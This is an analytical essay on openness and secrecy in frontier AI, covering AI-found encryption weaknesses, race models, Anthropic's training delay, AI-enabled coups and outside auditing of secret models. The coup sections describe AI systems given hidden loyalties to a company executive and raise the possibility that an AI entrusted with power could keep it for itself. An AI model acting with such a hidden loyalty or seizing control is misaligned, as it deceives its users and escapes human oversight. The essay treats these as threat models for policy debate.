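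Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and welcomes cooperation with security agencies. But she argues that holding back legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI labs.

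Goldwasser discloses in her article that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Practical methods for this generally rely on lattices, so the company benefits from trust in lattice cryptography and demand for it. Her argument about who else can make discoveries does not depend on that interest.

Two labs found weaknesses separately, which supports her. Anthropic wrote on 28 July that its published attacks were the strongest it had found so far, so it probably found the secret ones in the four months or so after that. If OpenAI found its weaknesses over much the same period, a third lab may soon do the same. This is only moderate evidence, because the two companies have similar resources and other labs may lack comparable models. The exact dates of discovery would help outsiders estimate how long the secret might last,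 which may be one reason the companies withheld them.

Goldwasser's argument is weaker if the research can be stolen, because a rival could then get an attack it would not have found alone for years. Whether the research is still worth doing depends on how people respond to the warning it makes possible. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival would find an attack on its own in December 2028, and that organisations would finish replacing their encryption at the end of 2030. Without any research by the labs, the rival could read new messages for two years. If the labs do the research, the rival steals it in June 2027, and the warning gets everyone to finish by the end of that year, the rival has only six months. But if people ignore the warning and still finish at the end of 2030, the rival has three and a half years.

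The labs have taken some of Goldwasser's advice. Their joint statement cited her article and defended testing their models' ability to break encryption, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could hinder both criminals and university cryptographers who want to test the new standards. In July Anthropic had worked with three universities on a public set of tests of how well AI models can break ciphers. If the companies now stop outsiders from using their models for such work while continuing it themselves, they will be the first to learn of the next weakness as well.

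## Does sharing AI research make a race to advanced AI more dangerous?

Just as defenders need time to replace weak encryption, an AI developer needs time to make its systems safe. It may have to use up some of its lead over rivals to get that time, and publishing its methods probably shortens that lead.

In 2017, when most leading AI companies still presented their latest work at conferences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considered how a policy of promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good. Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about code and science makes the control problem harder but helps with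 part of the political problem, because one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits.

### How publishing shortens a lead

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them can get close to the front and the leader's lead shrinks. Some safety work may have to wait until the AI is nearly finished, because a developer can't fully test its control over a machine it hasn't built. The leader would then have to pause to do this work just when its rivals were about to catch up.

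Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that for a while and look for something better, but in a close race it would fall behind.

A larger field also makes it more likely that at least one developer will go ahead without proper safeguards. If each developer near the front had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten.

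Suppose a leader could finish an advanced AI in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18. If the leader publishes its methods, the rival needs only 14 months, which cuts the lead from six months to two. Controlling the finished system takes another six months of work, a figure Bostrom also uses.

| | Methods secret | Methods published |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's lead | 6 months | 2 months |
| Longest pause before the rival catches up | 6 months | 2 months |
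| Share of the control work done by then | All of it | One third |
| Slowest pace the leader can afford without a pause | 67% of full speed | 86% of full speed |

Suppose publishing its research would cut the leading developer's lead from six months to two. The lost months matter only if making its AI reliably controllable takes between two and six months. In that case, a leader that publishes has to choose between releasing an AI it can't reliably control and letting a rival go first. If the work takes one month, the leader can publish and still finish in time, and if it takes five years, even a six-month lead is far too short.

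Publishing might also speed up the control work. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works, because they get constant feedback on how well it works. Outsiders could correct this bias if they could study the system. To make up for the lost lead in the example, their help would have to cut the control work from six months to two, which seems a lot to expect.

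Secrecy makes a race safer only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. A company that is six months ahead can use the time to test its AI, or to sell it before anyone else has a competing product.

### What Bostrom would still share

Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about how to build the AI. A rival that copies such a method becomes safer without getting closer to the leader. If sharing only the control research cut the work in the example to four months, the leader would keep its six-month lead and have two months to spare. In practice, safety research can be hard to separate from research on building AI, because a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

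Bostrom also favours openness about a developer's goals, plans and governance. If rivals expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners. In response to Bostrom's analysis, Krakovna (2016) suggested in *Clopen AI* that developers could publish the code that defines an AI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. That would be hard with today's language models, because training shapes their goals and abilities together, in the same weights.

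Bostrom was less sure about revealing how capable an AI is. Doing so would help society prepare and governments intervene, but it might also make rivals race harder.

Openness now can also work as a promise to share advanced AI later. Bostrom argued that a developer could avoid most of the harm to safety by publishing freely while AI is weak and stopping when it becomes dangerous. But he also saw that if everyone knows the developer can stop, its openness no longer assures anyone that it will share the benefits.

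OpenAI's founders had discussed such a switch when the company was a few weeks old. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as advanced AI got closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He worried that somebody unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware could use published research to build an unsafe AI. He still thought OpenAI should share everything in the short term, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI made the email public only in March 2024, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk. Researchers who had joined because of the company's openness would have wanted to know about it earlier.

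### Whose welfare counts?

Some of Bostrom's judgments depend on how much weight one gives to people alive now. Almost 1 percent of them die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, people alive now have a strong interest in getting it soon, and openness may speed it up a little. They also have an interest in a close race, because it makes it more likely that many people will get a share of the benefits. Bostrom points out that a share of an immensely rich future might be worth far more to a person than no share, while a large share might be only slightly better than a small one.

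Someone who cares equally about all future generations would mostly want to avoid a disaster that leaves humanity without a future. On that view, the leader's ability to pause matters far more than a delay of a few years.

### Who gains when everyone has the same ideas?

Openness makes a monopoly less likely, but it doesn't help all of the leader's rivals equally. Bostrom gives a simple model in a footnote. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes five key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in the time available. A group of ten such researchers has a 65 percent chance. If everyone keeps their ideas secret, the group is about 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five (6.5 to the fifth power). If four of the ideas are public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the fifth.

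Openness helps small groups if the last obstacle to advanced AI is an idea, but if the obstacle is compute, it helps whoever can buy the most computing power. Bostrom expected the second case to favour people and governments that were already rich and powerful. That case looks closer to the situation in 2026, when OpenAI could run about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

### A race in which safety costs speed

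*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models the race mathematically. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first advanced AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

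When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows:

$$s = \frac{\text{lead in capability}}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, and winning on those terms would be worth about 0.1 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.1. It therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it.

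If the leader publishes know-how that halves its lead to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. This illustrates Bostrom's argument about a shrinking lead.

### The danger of knowing where you stand

Armstrong and colleagues also used the model to study awareness, by changing what the teams know about capabilities without changing the capabilities. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, based on the paper's formulas.

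| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The differences between the columns are more useful than the percentages themselves, which aren't forecasts because nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on these scales. Teams are most careful when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, because it will probably lose the race anyway and so gives up little.

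When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, the winner is reckless if the two are close, which is much more common. If weak means in the bottom tenth of the range, both teams will be weak 1 percent of the time, but they will be within a tenth of the range of each other 19 percent of the time. This is why the last column is usually worse when enmity is high. With less enmity it can be better, as in the bottom row, because a team that doesn't much mind losing won't take much risk over a small gap in capability.

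More competitors usually increase the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity, a maximum capability of 2 and all information public, the risk rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five. They suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the danger by leaving fewer people in control.

### When luck can decide the race

In that model the highest score always wins, so even the slightest lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck. If one of two states has a score higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

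$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m \times d)}$$

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. A low *m* suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, and a high *m* suits one that improves on an existing design.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap in their capabilities compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one can be careful and still be likely to win. States that discover they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only if small leads are decisive and enmity is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous when *m*, which measures how decisive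 a small lead is, is above 6 and safer when it is below. As *m* approaches zero, revealing capabilities stops affecting the danger, because reducing safety hardly improves anyone's chances and all states choose full safety.

They illustrate this with episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles. American officials couldn't check his claim, believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its technology with Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

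The cases fit the theory loosely. Building more missiles isn't the same as building them less safely, and Emery-Xu and colleagues offer only one main example for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private). The missile case does show how expensive a wrong belief about a rival can be. Neither model includes such mistakes, because any information a team has about a rival is correct.

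Knowing how close rivals are may or may not make the AI race more dangerous. Leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and openly compare test scores, so they already know that they are close. If AI can increasingly build its own successors, a small lead may grow into a large one, which would make the race more decisive and this knowledge more dangerous. However, hiding the scores now might not ease the race. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects rivals to race whether or not the leader keeps quiet.

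Sharing research can sometimes persuade a competitor to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works somewhat like this, since countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear power. When the prize for being first is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is in a middle range. The pact also requires a way to check that the weaker side has stopped.

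### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, the work of making an AI's behaviour match what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

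Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. If it is nine months ahead of Chinese developers, six weeks is about a sixth of that lead.

But delaying one training run shortens a lead by much less than six weeks if research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks the model slightly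 underestimates the effect.

On this estimate, the delay reduced Anthropic's lead very little and gave the world very little extra time. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company would have had a gap between training runs anyway. Outsiders can't tell without knowing its original schedule. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, which suggests investors weren't worried, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

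The six weeks could still be worth more than two or three days. Someone who stole the model's weights could erase most of Anthropic's lead at once, as Soviet spies shortened the American lead on the atomic bomb. If the company uses the delay to prevent such a theft, it may protect more of its lead than it loses by waiting.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the policy lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposed that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would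 delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Research slows only a little because the company can keep using its previous model, which is nearly as good.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September 2026 essay, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Lifland thinks even two years would probably be too short, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. If Lifland is right, no American company has a long enough lead to do the work alone, however well it keeps its secrets, and the United States would need an agreement with China.

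Many people inside the companies also doubt that any one company can slow down enough by itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI progress. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sutskever was one of the signatories.

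### A safe lead is also power

A six-month lead gives a developer time to test its AI, but it also means that nobody else has anything as strong during that time. Musk gave concern about such concentrated power as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepts that a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future, but he still thinks its political effects are negative overall for avoiding catastrophe. If many independent groups have advanced AI, they may find it harder to agree on limits, and one of them could release something that nobody can defend against.

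Whether the longer lead is worth it depends on how bad a monopoly would be. Suppose, for illustration, that secrecy carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 40 percent chance of monopoly, while openness carries a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent chance of monopoly. Secrecy is the better choice if a monopoly is less than a third as bad as a disaster, and if it is worse than that, openness is better. Someone who expects a monopolist to be generous will therefore prefer secrecy, while someone who expects a permanent tyranny may think it almost as bad as the disaster and prefer openness.

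Amodei argues for leading by describing a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and wins recruits and customers by being careful, so that competitors copy it. He admits that this works better for a company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

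In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to giving Amodei so much power over the response. When Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A joint slowdown would let companies be careful without falling behind their competitors, which Amodei presents as an advantage. It would also tend to preserve their current ranking, because a newcomer that might have overtaken Anthropic would have to slow down too, unless the rules applied only to the leading companies.

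## What could a small group do with AI that others do not know about?

A company or government that leads in AI has the strongest systems to itself for a while, and its leaders could use them to gain power at home. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The argument concerns AI more advanced than that of 2025, able to outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning political strategy.

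### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Prussian officials, for example, ignored Frederick the Great's decrees on serfdom. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it eventually handed power to more democratic rulers.

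Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader can also take over gradually by filling the courts and legislature with supporters, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson calls this an executive coup. The leader needs a large coalition and has to keep giving its members reasons to go along.

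AI workers could replace much of the cooperation rulers need from other people. Forethought estimates that if AI were as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of its AI. Robots could do physical work, including fighting. A ruler with enough AI workers and robots wouldn't need to persuade soldiers or officials, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

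With AI, fewer people would also have to know about a secret project. Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration* (2025), notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project of that size with AI workers might need only a few dozen humans, who could keep a secret much more easily.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

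Forethought names three things that would make such a coup more likely, and they differ in how much other people know.

AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. During a war scare, for example, a president could publicly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The law might allow this, since nobody wrote it with robot soldiers in mind. These robots might then carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers could refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes a similar point about government offices. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how agencies use AI, and once AI has replaced the officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

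An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly putting one person's interests first. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at the company that made it. Millions of people could have access to such an AI without knowing whose interests it served. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very hard to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, but it expected this to become easier, especially if a company's own AI was much better than anything its auditors had.

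Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities, whether or not others know these capabilities exist. This could be dangerous even if no army or ministry had adopted AI, because the group could use its own AI for hacking, weapons research or political advice. It might also ask the AI how to get AI systems loyal to the group into the army.

### How access could narrow

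Few organisations can build frontier models. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as training costs rise. If one company automates AI research before the others, it could pull far ahead of them. A government might merge the projects into one to protect them from spies, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

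Access could narrow inside a company too. In 2025 many employees could use new models with few safety restrictions, and the public got a more limited version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer employees use them. A chief executive could still demand full access, citing productivity, as could a president, citing national security. Researchers who now need the best models for their work could lose access once AI does that work. The people at the top may also decide who gets the compute.

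Each of these steps can look sensible, so outsiders may find it hard to object. Weber saw the same difficulty with official secrets, since some official work did require secrecy. In April 2025 no rule required a company to tell the public what its internal models could do. 80,000 Hours adds that even a willing company might struggle to describe its models' capabilities without giving away sensitive information.

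These trends could also stall or reverse. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that automated AI research may speed up progress only briefly, letting slower companies catch up, and that strong commercial competition could keep good models widely available.

### What people can do if they know

Exclusive access to an AI and other people's ignorance of it do different kinds of harm. Suppose a president's office has an AI that is far better than anyone else's at political strategy. If the legislature knows, it can demand the same tool, cut the office's budget, hire a rival developer, or examine the president's deals more carefully. It is still the weaker side, but it can resist and bargain. If it doesn't know, it sees only that the president keeps winning. Telling the legislature about the AI would still leave the two sides unequal, but it would have little downside and would not put a dangerous tool in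 more hands.

Claude Mythos is a mild real-life example. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay from May 2026, treats Anthropic's restriction of the model as a case of exclusive access, in which one private company decided which organisations could use it to defend themselves. But because Anthropic had announced the model, critics could dispute its choices, the British government could publish test results, and companies outside the programme had some warning that attacks might get worse. If Anthropic had said nothing, its staff would still have had the model, but outsiders would have had no reason to prepare.

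Coups also depend on what people know about one another. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military plotters win by making soldiers expect them to win. This is why they capture radio stations and announce their victory. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could take over a country in this way. Suppose ten commanders all oppose a coup, but each will resist only if at least five others do. If each believes that only three others would, nobody resists and the coup succeeds. If they could tell one another their views, all ten would resist.

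People who know about a threat may still be unable to stop it. Davidson thinks a president building a loyal robot army would take less risk than a company using a hidden loyalty, because the president has no secret to protect. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity may also give ambitious people ideas, or lead each side to grab power before another does.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once thought openness would make AI development more dangerous. He feared that the winner of an intense race would be someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power, and thought the best protection was for responsible people to win it. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive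 task.

Kokotajlo expects the group that builds AGI to hide it for some months while using it to build something stronger. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, tougher competition, or an order to stop. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

That would leave perhaps a few dozen people to find out whether the AI was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would want to believe that they hadn't taken huge risks. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and others calculated that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments over AGI, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

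He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spies while the American public learns nothing, much as the Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not. He no longer relies on good people developing the AI first, because even they would be tempted to abuse so much power. For example, they might ask their AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made while developing it.

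The history of the atomic bomb supports Kokotajlo's point about spies better than his point about racing. Soviet spies had reported the Allied project years earlier, but Stalin made a bomb his first priority only after the public demonstration at Hiroshima. An AI company that announced a breakthrough might likewise make a rival government try harder, even if that government's spies had already reported it. Kokotajlo could answer that AI companies already attract far more attention than nuclear physics did in 1941.

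He proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do, that at least ten thousand outside researchers should have monitored access to them, and that companies should publish their reasons for thinking them safe. He does not want companies to publish the weights, so terrorists would still not get the model itself. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the safety problem, though he is less sure of these policies than of the case against secrecy.

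### How large is the gap in 2026?

Kokotajlo guessed in an essay that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He had kept a draft for about a year before publishing it, so the guess may be older than the publication date suggests.

The longer a group keeps a new capability secret, the less time others have to respond. Suppose the group needs ten months with the capability to become too strong to stop, and others need six months to stop it once they know. If they learn of it at once, they have four months to spare. If they find out after three months, they have one month to spare, and if they find out after nine, they are five months too late. Faster progress would make the same period of secrecy more serious. If AI made research ten times as fast, three months of secrecy would hide as much progress as two and a half years would at the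 old pace.

Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the gap between their internal and public models, and some well-known examples show only that a company delayed a release. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model for months. OpenAI had already announced that this model performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition, so people knew it existed even though they couldn't use it.

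In 2026 the difference between restricted and public models was sometimes very small. The Dreamers (2026), a little-known website that tracks such models, recorded a general score of 83.4 for the restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 1 September, against 83.1 for the public Claude Fable 5. By 20 November a newer public model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.9 points higher than Mythos 5. A general score may miss the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and the website can list only models that companies have disclosed.

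The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models are better evidence about public awareness. The companies probably found them between late July and mid-November, and the public first heard on 2 December. The delay was probably between two weeks and four months, and most of that range is shorter than Kokotajlo's guess. However, the public still doesn't know exactly what the models can do. We can't learn much about the typical delay from one case, and a capability that stayed secret would not appear in the evidence.

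The gap in access may now grow. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

### Would somebody talk?

AI companies find it hard to keep big secrets. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that employees often move between companies. He thought outsiders would have heard if a leading company had abandoned the transformer, the basic design behind today's language models. Davidson agreed that a company that told its staff about a planned coup would soon regret it.

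Forethought argues that automation removes the people who might reveal a plot. Plotters also don't have to tell anyone their whole plan. For example, an engineer may know that the chief executive has a private copy of the best model without knowing what it is for. Kokotajlo thinks that if the president were involved, the White House could help discredit a whistleblower.

A large AI project is hard to hide because it needs investors, electricity and data centres that anyone can photograph from the air. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or designing weapons. Leaks probably offer good protection while companies employ thousands of researchers, but they would probably offer little if companies came to employ only a few.

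### What if several companies are level?

Nobody has exclusive access if three companies have equally good AI. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. It had forecast that the others would be three to nine months behind the leader. A critic replied that it no longer made sense to speak of one leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. By either assessment, a monopoly looked less likely than the forecasters had expected.

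Davidson thinks having even two separate companies would reduce the danger a good deal. Each could examine the other's AI for hidden loyalties, and an army could use both, with one company's AI controlling a robot and the other's able to switch it off. For the same reason, Forethought advises governments not to merge the leading projects unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

But competition between companies doesn't stop power from concentrating within each one. The chief executives of three rival companies could each have a model that no one else in their company may use, and a president could demand access to all three models. A two-month lead might grow quickly if AI took over the research, though nobody knows how strong that effect would be. 80,000 Hours says that stricter government oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

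### From good advice to control of an army

Secret access to an AI that gives brilliant advice would not give a small group command of any troops. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup without AI loyal to the group throughout the government and army. A group with only a private AI would have to do something closer to science fiction, such as secretly building its own weapons in automated factories.

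Davidson also doubts that one AI system would ever run a whole army. He expects hundreds of systems to control different equipment, with military reviewers looking for flaws and foreign spies. A company that hid a loyalty in its product would also have to worry that someone might find it years later with a better test.

AI may also learn strategy more slowly than hacking or mathematics because it gets less practice with clear results. A programmer can check at once whether code works, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. Davidson was more impressed by AI's ability to persuade. Speaking from memory, he described a study in which AI comments on Reddit ranked among the most persuasive.

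A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Filan suggested that a chief executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 1 in 20 chance that the AI had goals of its own and would keep the power for itself. Davidson agreed that this worry could deter people, but he already expected companies to put AI into armies and governments despite similar doubts.

The essay on Mythos suggests that a group might need much less than an army, because a few people with a strong hacking model could disrupt important systems during a political crisis and change the outcome. This is easier to believe than a secret robot factory, but to rule, the group would still need people to obey its orders, even if it had cut off the capital's electricity.

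### Arming other small groups

Giving everyone access is one remedy for the dangers of exclusive access, but the essay on Mythos also warns that a serious attack will take fewer people and less skill as similar models spread. Forethought therefore recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several independent groups, not with everyone.

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
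|---|---|
| Military research | Nobody without oversight from several government bodies |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and outside auditors |
| Political strategy and general analysis | The public where possible, otherwise groups that include all political parties |

Project Glasswing roughly follows the advice on hacking, except that Anthropic chose the members. The essay on Mythos objects that no agreed rules guided this choice. It adds that a country which can't defend its networks without an American company's model is not fully sovereign over those networks.

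Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups are a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he hadn't compared them in depth. He argues that very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power and some of them already control AI. Defenders can also prepare for a biological attack, which nearly everyone wants to prevent. But most people who want more power would stop well short of a coup, while a single terrorist with the right tool could do enormous damage.

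Another objection is that a coup might prevent something worse. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of Forethought's report on the forum LessWrong, responded to the authors' remark that the risk would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The reader argued that if a human takeover destroyed a tenth of the future's value and ended the AI race, it would be better than a race with more than a 10 percent chance of losing everything to AI.

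The authors accepted that, for this reason, measures against coups need care. But they replied that plotters would have to give AI a lot of power with few humans supervising it, which would also make it easier for the AI to take over. Some measures, such as independent audits, reduce both dangers.

### How likely is it?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI, but called the estimate "very made up". He reasoned that a leader would have to attempt something outrageous and succeed. If each step has a 40 percent chance, the chance of both is 16 percent, which he treated as roughly 10. He wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a company and a government could each try. He considers countries such as China and Russia more exposed, since their leaders have already removed most of the checks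 on their power.

The 10 percent covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, including one with openly loyal robots, so the chance of a coup that depends on a hidden capability must be lower. That chance also depends on what outsiders know. If early warning halved the chance that an attempt would succeed, Davidson's 16 percent would fall to 8.

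## Can outsiders check a secret AI project without spreading its dangerous parts?

People can respond early to a dangerous AI only if somebody outside the company finds out about it. AI companies object that outsiders who know enough to judge a model may also know enough to help a rival or a criminal build one. But outsiders can learn that an AI is dangerous without learning how to build it, just as a note on the door can tell tenants about a master key without teaching anyone to cut one. Companies and governments are trying several ways to share warnings without sharing the know-how, and these differ in who learns what and who decides whether the public hears about it.

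### Using a model through its developer

Toby Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for arrangements in which people use a model that stays on the developer's machines, as OpenAI chose for GPT-3. The developer can limit what people do with the model, watch for misuse and close accounts. Users can run the model but gain little of the know-how behind it, apart from what they can get by distillation. Their questions may also reveal a lot to the developer about their own work.

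A user who finds a fault can usually publish it without the developer's permission. But researchers need their accounts for future studies, so they have a reason not to annoy the company. In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith.

Structured access is a poor check on secret projects because people can test only the models that a company offers them. This limit applies even to those who test models before release. OpenAI has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and before it released GPT-5 they examined hacking, deception and help with laboratory work, among other things.

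Testers can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. Someone who gives it 1,000 test tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing this. If the company's staff have given it a million tasks, their records should contain about a hundred cases. An outsider who can search those records learns much more about the danger, but also sees more information that a rival would want.

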